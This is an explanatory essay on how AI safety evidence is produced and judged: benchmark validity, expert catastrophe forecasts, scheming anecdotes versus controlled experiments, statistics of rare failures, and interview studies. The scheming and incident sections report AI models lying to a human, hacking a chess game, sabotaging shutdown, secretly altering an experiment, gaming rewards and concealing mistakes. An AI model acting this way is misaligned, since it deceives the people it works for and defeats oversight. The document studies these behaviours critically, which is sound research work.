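*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tried to test validity statistically by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked the models in similar orders, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were frequently close to zero or negative.

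BBQ, a test of social bias, seems to measure the wrong thing. Its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, but Desai and colleagues found that this score agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or only because it reasons badly.

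In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 AI models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. They compared statistical models that gave each AI model a single trait with one that gave it separate traits for direct requests, requests inside a longer text and requests for copyrighted material. The best single-trait model predicted held-out answers with an error of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for the model with separate traits. This suggests that one general tendency to refuse does not alone explain the results. Two AI models with the same HarmBench score may therefore fail in quite different ways, for example if one reproduces song lyrics and the other helps with cybercrime.

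Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to estimate the abilities behind benchmark scores. Earlier researchers had found what looked like one general ability behind many different scores. Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, none of which tested safety, and argued that this apparent ability was mostly a proxy for model size. A statistical model that treated size and ability separately was better at predicting scores on most tasks it had not been fitted to.

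These methods can show that two tests measure different things, or that one test measures several things at once, but not which definition people ought to use. Researchers who scored many models under the narrow and broad definitions of demeaning text might find a weak correlation, but they would still not know whether patronising praise is demeaning. Desai and colleagues accept that weak agreement among safety benchmarks may reflect the nature of the concept rather than poor measurement.

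### Experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe

Benchmark scores summarise things that models did, whereas experts who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe have no past catastrophes to count. Their estimates are measures of how strongly they expect one after weighing arguments, analogies and whatever evidence they know of.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Experts answered separately for slow progress, in which AI is still a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The table gives the median answers.

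| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These definitions are much more precise than those in many benchmarks, but the numbers are very hard to check. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. If there is no catastrophe by 2100, a person who said 10% scores 0.01 and one who said 1% scores 0.0001. Both scores are good, and a single outcome provides little evidence about who judged the risk better. Forecasters can build a record on nearer questions, such as next year's losses from cybercrime, but skill at those may not carry over to events decades away.

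In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) objects that a single probability hides how much an expert doesn't know. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to degree 1/6. Only two faces are known to be blank, so a star is plausible to degree 4/6. The gap between these figures represents ignorance about the three hidden faces, which a single estimate of 1/3, based on the visible faces, would hide.

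Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to 1, for their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. An expert who thinks the evidence is complete might answer 0.25, 0.75 and 0, while one who thinks there is hardly any evidence might answer 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. Both could state a probability of 25%, since each puts a quarter of their certainty on catastrophe.

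This is a good reason to ask experts about their evidence as well as their probability, but a weaker reason to give up probabilities altogether. A government that has to choose now between two policies needs some view of how likely the harm is, even if the evidence is poor. Lohn's three numbers are also subjective, and people may find it even harder to quantify their ignorance than a risk.

Other critics focus on the questions and the respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, partly because some questions told respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform humans at every task. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risks carefully. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential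 Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Their lack of worry may come from not having encountered the arguments, or they may not have read the arguments because they find the danger implausible. About 90% of the people Field invited did not respond, so the pattern may not hold for experts in general.

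### What numbers make possible

Many of these problems would have been much harder to find without numbers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell could apply a different scorer to the same responses and see how much the results changed, which nobody can do with a general impression that a model is safe. Desai and colleagues could find out what BBQ measures because many models had been tested on it. Producing numbers still requires judgement, but other people can then find out how much a particular judgement matters.

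They also make mistakes easier to catch. Yu and colleagues estimate how often a harmful exchange occurs in real use with this formula:

Frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common such requests are

For violence and extremism, Yu and colleagues give a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.0079. Multiplying the non-refusal rate by the prevalence gives 0.0015, but the printed result is 0.0115. For sexual content, a refusal rate of 0.848 and a prevalence of 0.0593 give 0.0090, but the printed result is 0.0012. Swapping the two prevalences produces the printed figures, so Yu and colleagues probably mixed up two rows. Readers could not have noticed the discrepancy if the paper had said only that violent exchanges were "considerably more common".

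Critics can also check whether a number has been described correctly. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel predicted that 23% of its own members would later say that the scenario of rapid AI progress fitted best. A report from the panel presented this figure as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the error, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel.

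Numbers also make comparison possible. Two experts who both call a catastrophe "unlikely" may seem to agree even when their estimates are far apart. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group put the risk at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%, which is 250 times as high. In the 2026 survey, the median expert thought a catastrophe by 2100 would be five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. Policymakers who trust neither probability can still ask experts to defend that ratio.

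A fixed test limits selective reporting. When someone quotes three alarming conversations with a chatbot, readers can't tell whether those were the only three or were picked from thousands. A researcher who reports a score on 400 published prompts has to count every answer, including the dull and embarrassing ones. Announcing the prompts, the scorer and the analysis in advance also leaves the researcher much less room to choose whatever looks best afterwards.

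### Whether numbers are harder to manipulate

One technical student whom Bo and colleagues interviewed thought qualitative evidence was perhaps easier to manipulate than quantitative evidence. This is true when the quantitative evidence comes from a test that is already settled and published, but much less true of the choices made before the test or the choice of which results to publicise.

A company that wants a favourable number rarely has to falsify anything. The makers of Model B could adopt the narrow definition of demeaning text and truthfully report 6%. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, switching between two published scorers changed the unsafe rate for the same responses from 45% to 12%. The same data can also be summarised fairly in more than one way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the answers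 to one question about human extinction or permanent disempowerment had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and a journalist could put either figure in a headline.

Another choice is whether to account for how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues' trial benchmark tested how models respond to teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, 12.5% of each model's replies fell below the standard for a good response, for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. But Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential for harm was about 14 times as great, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. OpenAI could honestly cite the equal failure rates while a competitor cited the 14-fold difference.

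Companies can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and chance moves each one's score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Kearns cites research by Singh and colleagues which found that selective reporting by companies had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between models. Developers may also train a model on questions like those in a test, which raises its score more than its ability.

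Qualitative researchers can be just as selective, for example by leaving out interviewees who disagree with them, and their selectivity is often harder to prove. Anyone with the outputs and the scorer can recalculate a benchmark result, but privacy may prevent researchers from publishing interview transcripts, and a second reader can interpret an interview differently without either reader having cheated. However, readers of an interview study know that its conclusions are the researcher's interpretation, while readers who see "6%" may not realise that the figure also involved interpretation.

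The protection therefore comes from openness about how the number was produced. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend that developers publish the full scoring procedure, list the alternatives they considered and report whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. For Model B, developers would publish the 54% and 6% figures together.

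## What a single observed case of AI behaviour can establish

Some of the best-known evidence that AI models deceive people comes from single transcripts rather than benchmark scores, which summarise many outputs. Much of this evidence concerns scheming, which researchers define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want. In published demonstrations, models have hidden an insider trade from a simulated manager and altered the board during a chess game. Researchers disagree about how much such cases prove.

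*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. One of its examples is Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised like a child and taught American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs in the first few years, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". This one moment from years of signing can't show whether she combined two words to name something new, as her admirers concluded, signed for the water and then for the bird, or hit on the combination by chance.

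The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to find the same ability in a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He documented every interaction between Nim and his trainers so he could count the signs and analyse them statistically. When he played back the videos, he saw the trainers unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. One famous "sentence" of 16 signs was a repeated request for an orange, without any grammar. Nim had perhaps only learned to keep signing until food arrived. Funders abandoned the research after Terrace published his results in 1979. Terrace needed both quantitative and qualitative work to overturn the anecdotes. He used the counts to learn what Nim usually did, and he noticed the prompting by watching the tapes closely.

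Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of scheming research, each similar to a problem with the ape studies. They object that much of the evidence is anecdotal and that researchers often publish it in blog posts or social media threads without peer review.

They also object that many studies lack a hypothesis and a control condition, a comparison in which the suspected cause is absent. In the chess study, for example, they accept that OpenAI's model o3 was hacking when it tried to rewrite the board, which it did in 74% of games. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though such moves could just be bad ones.

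Critics also complain that researchers have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. A model told to recommend one dessert, but also told that another is better, may waver between them, and nobody will be alarmed. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many scheming experiments have the same structure with a more menacing story.

Finally, Summerfield and colleagues think researchers exaggerate their findings by describing models as if they had human minds. One team concluded that models "know" when someone is testing them, because the models could tell transcripts of tests from those of ordinary conversations. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to claiming that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones.

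They want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they do not claim that future models are unlikely to scheme. They also acknowledge that some of the studies already have good controls.

### How the CAPTCHA story lost its context

The most famous anecdote comes from the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI described the model's safety tests. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

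*The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals, the group that ran the test, gives a fuller account. The researchers' prompt gave the model a TaskRabbit account. The model could not browse the web, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the resulting pages. When another CAPTCHA blocked the model, a researcher replaced its next step with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The puzzle had timed out by the time the model submitted the worker's final answer, and the researcher ended the run.

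The model seems to have come up with the false reply itself. Just before it, the model wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and ARC Evals attribute only the earlier hint to a researcher. ARC Evals published a long transcript but withheld the exact prompts, so readers can't rule out that something in the prompts encouraged the lie. Summerfield and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they write that the prompts and transcript are not publicly available.

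People left out much of this when they retold the story. In Vice, Cox quoted a description that starts with the model messaging the worker, after the researchers had done their part. The one-sentence description in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, omits the researchers' help. The database lists the case under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", although people had set the overall goal.

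The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible excuse to get past a suspicious stranger, but poor evidence that it would have thought on its own to hire someone. It also provides no evidence of how often the model lied.

### When one case is enough

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on four of the criticised papers, welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it. He accepts that researchers need controls and repeatable measurements to claim that a failure is likely. But he defends the anecdote as an existence proof, a single case that shows something can happen but not how often. He thinks the need for controls depends on which of three claims a researcher is making.

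A claim about propensity is about how often a system behaves in a given way under stated conditions. Hubinger considers controls essential for such claims, because researchers can easily make a model show almost any tendency by instructing it to.

One case can establish a capability if the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident. For example, if a model writes a correct proof of a difficult theorem, researchers don't need a control group to conclude that it can do so. Hubinger adds that researchers who don't look carefully can mistake simple behaviour for something more sophisticated.

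Controls matter least when the aim is to refute a supposed guarantee, such as "the model always follows its specification", because one clear violation is enough, whatever caused it. Red-teamers search for such violations.

Hubinger is right about the logic, but refuting a guarantee is useful only if somebody believed it, and he says himself that models do not always follow their specifications. In practice, he wants developers to disclose every kind of violation they know of. A single case helps with that when it reveals a kind of failure that nobody had listed. It also has to be a real instance of that failure. For example, a bad chess move does not count as cheating.

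Summerfield and colleagues had anticipated a similar defence. They imagine a tennis player who calls an opponent's serve out when it was in. We can't tell from one wrong call whether the player cheats or made a mistake. Hubinger could agree, since he too thinks claims about a tendency need more than one case. Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a model able to scheme is less dangerous if it has no tendency to, because people can tell a compliant model what to do. This offers little reassurance if the person giving the instructions is malicious.

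The two sides disagree more about presentation. Summerfield and colleagues write that the researchers behind Anthropic's blackmail study "admit" in supplementary material that they designed the scenario to encourage unethical behaviour. Hubinger replies that the researchers prominently presented it as a stress test from the start. He also thinks it is often unfair to blame researchers when journalists misread their work, because public reactions are hard to predict. He suspects the early ape-language researchers were closer to the truth than the comparison implies.

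Hubinger is least sympathetic to the complaint about mental language. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals nothing about the actor's own desires. Hubinger accepts the comparison but argues that if a model plays characters, people can sensibly describe what those characters believe and want. He adds that the character that matters most is the helpful assistant that users usually meet.

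Saying that the assistant character "wants" to avoid being shut down may be a reasonable way to talk, but one transcript cannot support the claim. If the character does want this, it should resist in many situations and stop resisting when nothing threatens it. Saying what a model wants is therefore partly a claim about its propensities, and by Hubinger's own standard such claims need controls.

### What a number of runs can establish

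One failure refutes "never", but it leaves the rate very uncertain. Suppose that a model misbehaves in one of 100 runs. The best estimate of the rate is 1%, and the standard exact method gives a 95% interval from about 0.03% to 5.4%. At the lower end, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing any failures in 100 runs. At the upper end, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing as few as one. If *p* is the true rate:

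Lower end: 1 − (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.03%

Upper end: (1 − *p*)^100 + 100*p*(1 − *p*)^99 = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 5.4%

The failure could therefore happen about once in 4,000 runs or once in 18.

If the model never misbehaves in 300 runs, the lower end is zero, and the upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%

A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of runs. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes its use in emergency medicine, where a treatment that has caused no complications so far may still be risky. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), which applies such methods to comparisons between language models, gives the two-sided version, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and raises the bound to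 1.2%.

Even a bound of 1% may not be reassuring. If a model fails once in 10,000 runs, a researcher who runs it 300 times has a 97% chance of seeing no failures, but a company that runs it a million times should expect about 100. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, rare failures become almost certain when enough people use a model. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

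These calculations also assume that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with AI agents. After a session in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted, the next session in the same project had a 51.9% chance of such a problem, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. If the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and every repetition of a task has the same result, the researcher has only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 10%.

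The bounds also hold only for the conditions that the researcher sampled. Suppose that all 300 runs involved routine tasks, on which the model never misbehaves. In real use, one task in ten puts the model under pressure, and it misbehaves in 20% of those. The true rate is:

0.1 × 20% = 2%

This is twice the upper bound, although the researcher calculated the bound correctly. Another 3,000 routine runs would lower the bound to about 0.1% and make it even more misleading. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticises single propensity scores because they depend, as this bound does, on the mix of situations in the test.

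Published rates of scheming range from zero to 100% depending on the conditions, so a rate from one experiment can't be taken as the rate for AI models in general. In one game in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025), every model chose deception over confession every time, without being prompted to. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (2026), Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues at Google gave Gemini models opportunities to scheme during coding tasks in the company's own research software. They found no unprompted scheming, though the models sometimes schemed when prompts encouraged it.

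### Finding the cause of one incident

After a serious incident, investigators usually want to know why it happened before they ask how often it might happen again. Social scientists who study single events, such as a revolution or the outbreak of a war, have a method for this called process tracing. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* defines it as a way to draw descriptive and causal inferences from "diagnostic pieces of evidence". BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* describes these as clues within a case that help decide between rival explanations.

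In a hypothetical case, a company finds that its AI coding agent deleted a log file overnight. The log recorded that the agent had broken the payment system. The agent may have deleted the log to conceal its mistake, or it may have been clearing out old files that happened to include the log.

A hoop test is one that an explanation has to pass to remain plausible. If the agent deleted the log to conceal the mistake, it must have known what the log contained, so it had almost certainly opened the log first. If access records show that it never opened the log, investigators can practically rule out concealment. If it did open the log, they have learned little, because a careful agent might also read old files before deleting them.

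A smoking-gun test works the other way round. Suppose the investigators find that the agent replaced the log with a copy that lacked only the entry about its mistake. That would strongly support concealment, because routine tidying would hardly ever produce such a copy. If they find no such copy, concealment remains possible, since the agent could have just deleted the file. As BetterEvaluation explains, failing such a test weakens an explanation without eliminating it.

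According to an article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (Spring 2014), these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, which means updating the probability of each explanation according to how well it predicts the evidence. Suppose the investigators initially assign a 10% probability to concealment and 90% to tidying. The table uses invented probabilities for the two clues.

| Clue | Chance of the clue if concealment | Chance of the clue if tidying | Probability of concealment if they find the clue | Probability of concealment if they don't |
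|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opened the log first (hoop test) | 99% | 50% | 18% | 0.2% |
| The agent left a copy without its mistake (smoking-gun test) | 30% | 1% | 77% | 7% |

For example, the calculation for the edited copy is:

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 77%

One clue from one incident can therefore raise the probability of an explanation from 10% to 77%. The size of the increase depends on how much better one explanation predicts the clue than the other does, and judging that requires knowledge of the software. If investigators learned that the company's tidying program damages files and leaves such copies 20% of the time, the same discovery would raise the probability only to 14%. Mahoney, who also co-wrote the paper on two research cultures, uses the term "straw in the wind" for tests like this, which provide some evidence but do not settle the question.

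Investigators might also find that the agent had written, "The reviewer must not see this." Summerfield and colleagues consider such reasoning suggestive, but they caution that the text a model writes before acting may only partly reflect the process that produced the action. The edited copy would be better evidence because it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

Unlike historians, investigators of AI incidents can rerun events. The company could restore its files and start the agent again, sometimes with the mistake in the log and sometimes without it. If the agent deleted the log in 40 of 50 runs with the mistake and in 3 of 50 without it, the mistake would almost certainly be a cause of the deletion. The investigators would still not know how often the agent conceals mistakes in other companies' systems, or whether it would hide a different kind of mistake.

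### Newer studies with controls

Several research teams have since published experiments of this kind. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as interfering with a control that would shut the system down. They wrote eight versions of each task, varying conditions such as whether the shortcut was useful and whether the official procedure worked. A program checked the files to see whether the model had taken the shortcut.

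The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Making the task impossible to finish by the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

The overall rate of 5.1% varies widely by model and task. Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases. They took the shortcut in 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Three tasks account for 73 cases. The overall rate also includes runs on two versions of each task that permitted the shortcut, so it doesn't measure only disobedience.

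Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues classify only the action and do not assume a motive. They also describe an example of why controls matter. Researchers reported that models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down, but a follow-up analysis found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this behaviour.

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) respond to the criticism by Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the same institute. Järviniemi's team registered its plan in advance and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. The team varied 12 features of each situation independently of one another. Six were strategic features, such as whether the agent's goals conflicted with people's, which should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. The other six included general instructions and the date.

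The strategic and non-strategic features predicted misbehaviour about equally well. Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference, which is some evidence that the models were not calculating consequences. But Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the models may not have detected this feature, because the scenarios often presented it subtly.

They also describe a mistake that researchers can make when studying rare behaviour. Their first scenarios usually produced no misbehaviour, so they had to change them until some appeared. Suppose a scenario includes a threat to replace the model, and a researcher keeps adjusting the scenario until the model misbehaves. If the researcher then removes the threat, the misbehaviour will probably become rarer even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher chose adjustments that happened to work with the threat present.

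To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. This makes their comparisons between conditions more trustworthy, but they acknowledge that the results may not carry over to ordinary use because they designed the scenarios to produce misbehaviour. Some models also wrote that they were probably being tested.

Other researchers have addressed the complaints about ambiguity and menacing stories. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a registered experiment on cheating in impossible programming tasks, varied the pressure on the models. It also included versions with one extra sentence explaining what to do when a test contradicts the specification, which helps distinguish cheating from confusion about the instructions.

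*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines whether training teaches models to please whoever grades them. The researchers gave versions of o3 contrasting beliefs about what their graders and other people wanted, then compared only the style of the code the models wrote, even when a task involved sabotage or dishonesty. This is close to the dessert test that Summerfield and colleagues had in mind, because a preference for one coding style sounds harmless.

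None of these experiments estimates how often models misbehave in everyday use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gave a predicted rate for each. After the release, they compared the predictions with real conversations with the new model.

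Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is perfect). But for GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the rewards used in training. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. Even at the higher rate, a researcher who examined 300 random replies would have a 90% chance of finding no cases.

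The newer studies largely answer the objections about anecdotes and missing controls, but they are weaker on theory. Järviniemi and colleagues say they did not manage to build an explicit model of how the AI systems make decisions. Prevalence estimates are also still scarce where they matter most for scheming. Williams and colleagues' main results come from ChatGPT conversations and exclude OpenAI's coding agent, although agents have more opportunity to act against people's wishes.

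In a 2026 case study, Anthropic reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an AI experiment, let it appear successful, and disclosed the change only when someone asked directly. Krakovna and colleagues found no unprompted scheming by Gemini models at Google, but the two findings are compatible because the conditions were different. A laboratory that wants Gemini to run experiments unsupervised can learn from the case study what to look for, but it would have to count failures in its own experiments to learn how often they happen.

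## What interviews and fieldwork can establish about AI's effects on people

Interviews and fieldwork, in which researchers spend time where people live or work, can reveal what AI does in someone's life and how that person explains it. Researchers need these methods because they can't repeat a person's experience the way engineers can restart an AI agent a hundred times to find out what changes its behaviour. To understand how someone came to rely on a chatbot over a year, they have to ask the person about it or watch it happen. Interviews and fieldwork are much weaker evidence of how many other people have the same experience.

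### From participants to themes

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) examines how people come to trust generative AI for emotional support. The researchers sought adults who already used it this way at least once a week and were comfortable discussing it. Of 178 people who expressed interest, 61 met the criteria, 32 agreed to take part and 24 finished. The researchers excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health, so the study left out some of the people for whom relying on a chatbot might be most risky.

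For two weeks, participants filled in an online form soon after each emotional conversation with a chatbot. The form had 12 questions, including why they had turned to AI, what they had felt, and how much they trusted it. They could also attach the conversation. Volpato then interviewed each participant for 25 to 75 minutes. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the interviewer brings a list of questions but can follow up on unexpected answers.

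Volpato and colleagues used thematic analysis, which starts with coding, or attaching short labels to passages. One participant called AI the "quickest option", and another wrote that "it's there whenever I'm in trouble". A coder might label the first remark "speed" and the second "availability". A theme is a broader idea that connects several codes. The team put both remarks under the theme "greater convenience", which all 24 participants mentioned in some form. One researcher coded the 92 diary entries, then the interviews, and adjusted the themes to fit both. The whole team discussed the themes and went through five versions.

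Volpato and colleagues found that participants trusted chatbots partly because personalisation made the chatbots feel familiar, and partly because participants felt in control of the conversation. The team also analysed 75 chat transcripts and found that the chatbots' language was uniformly personalised, positive and persuasive. The researchers think this language encourages trust but may also make it harder for users to remember that they are talking to a machine. Users might not have mentioned the uniformity in an interview, because few people compare their chatbot's style with that of other people's chatbots.

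Once researchers have a theme, they should look for people who do not fit it. If the theme is that familiarity creates trust, the most useful interviewee is someone who finds a chatbot familiar and distrusts it anyway. That person might be uneasy about how much the chatbot remembers, and the researchers would then need to distinguish the comfort of being known from the worry about privacy. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an interview study of AI companionship, describes using such cases to refine categories. Volpato and colleagues reported only themes that applied to at least a quarter of participants. This makes the results easier to read, but it could leave out an important exception that involves just one person.

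### What a questionnaire would have missed

*If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) cites survey results in which 53% of employees did not tell their employers about their use of AI at work. Earlier researchers attributed this secrecy to shame or a wish to seem more impressive.

Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 people in fields such as law, data science, human resources and the creative industries. All of them used generative AI for work at least once a week and had spent more than a year in their current role. Some saw hiding AI use as a skill, and thought that removing the telltale signs of AI from a piece of work proved their expertise, since only someone who knew the field well could do it. But interviewees also said that they learned a lot about AI from colleagues who shared what they knew, so people who hide their methods take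 away a chance for others to learn.

A questionnaire could have asked people why they hid their AI use, but whoever wrote it would have had to think of the possible answers first. If the options were embarrassment, fear of the boss and wanting to look good, somebody who was proud of a seamless edit would probably have chosen the last one, and nobody would have noticed the difference. An open text box might have revealed that motive, but only if the respondent explained it clearly without follow-up questions. The difference could matter to an employer, because reassuring staff that AI is allowed might help those who are ashamed but do little for those who think good work should show no trace of it.

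The interviews also have limits. Xia and colleagues excluded people whose employers banned AI, who have a simpler reason to hide using it. Interviewees may also have preferred to describe themselves as skilful rather than ashamed. A follow-up survey could now list pride in concealment as an option and count how many people choose it.

Fieldwork lets researchers rely less on what people say about themselves. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. According to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?*, they observed work on site two days a week and conducted about 40 interviews. Counts, writing for the University of California, reports that employees who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without being asked. In a passage quoted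 by Willison (2026), the researchers describe people writing code by hand while AI generated another version, or reviving long-postponed tasks because AI could handle them in the background.

An employee in this position could truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether AI saves them time, because each task takes less time. Someone who watches the whole day can see other tasks fill the saved time. However, the researchers studied one company, and a new product or nervous managers could also have made people work harder. To show that AI was the cause, the researchers would need to compare these employees with similar ones who did not have it.

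### Whether ten people are too few

People often dismiss interview studies because they have so few participants. Whether ten people are too few depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. If 20% of a population holds a view, the probability that at least one of ten randomly chosen people holds it is:

1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

The table gives the same probability for rarer views and larger samples.

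| Share of the population with the view | 10 interviews | 20 interviews | 30 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 96% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 79% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Ten interviews will usually reveal common views but often miss rare ones, and they give only a very rough estimate of how common a view is. If two of the ten interviewees hold a view, the 95% interval for the share of the population that holds it runs from about 3% to 56%.

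The table's figures are also correct only if everyone who holds the view mentions it. If only half do, the chance of hearing a view held by 20% of people at least once in ten interviews falls from 89% to 65%, the same as for a view that 10% hold and always mention. A good interviewer can partly make up for a small sample by asking follow-up questions that get reluctant people to speak.

Most interview researchers use purposive sampling, which means choosing people for what they can reveal about the research question rather than at random. For example, *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people in close relationships with chatbots. The researchers found them through an online platform where users openly discuss such relationships.

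Purposive sampling, which means choosing participants for a relevant characteristic, can make a small study far more informative. Suppose that 2% of chatbot users have a close relationship with a chatbot, and that 30% of these hide it from their partner. Only 0.6% of all users then hide such a relationship, so interviews with ten randomly chosen users have about a 6% chance of including someone who does. If the researcher instead interviews ten people who have close relationships with chatbots, and they are typical of that group, the chance is 97%.

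But the researcher can no longer use the sample to estimate how common anything is among chatbot users. If three of the ten hide their relationship, that isn't evidence that 30% of users do. Even the 97% is too high for people recruited from an open forum, where secretive users seldom post. Researchers can partly compensate by recruiting from several places. Xia and colleagues recruited from varied professions for a related reason. They write that they aimed to extend existing interpretations, not to give a generalisable account of behaviour.

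### When to stop interviewing

Many researchers stop interviewing when they reach saturation, the point at which new interviews add no new categories. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, the researchers interviewed three more people with varied backgrounds late in the study. These interviews fitted the existing themes and produced no new categories, which the researchers took as a sign of saturation.

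Three interviews in a row without a new category are weak evidence of saturation. Even if each further interview had a 50% chance of producing a new category, three in a row would produce none 12.5% of the time. The full set of 18 interviews is stronger evidence. If the interviewees were a random sample, a category that 20% of users would mention had only a 2% chance of never coming up, and one that 10% would mention had a 15% chance. It is therefore reasonable to claim saturation for the common experiences of people like those interviewed, but not for rare experiences, which may include the most serious harms.

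Interpretive researchers have a deeper objection to saturation, which suggests that a population contains a fixed stock of themes that researchers can finish collecting. If themes come partly from the questions that researchers bring to a transcript, they can't run out. For example, a researcher who reads the same 18 interviews with money in mind might notice that people describe their AI companion differently after they start paying for it. On this view, researchers should stop when they judge that they have enough material to support their interpretation.

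### Whether coders should agree

Many researchers test their coding by checking how closely two independent coders agree. In *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), two coders rated the specificity of interviewees' answers on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the same rating 53% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time. They also rated each answer's relevance, and agreed exactly 93% of the time.

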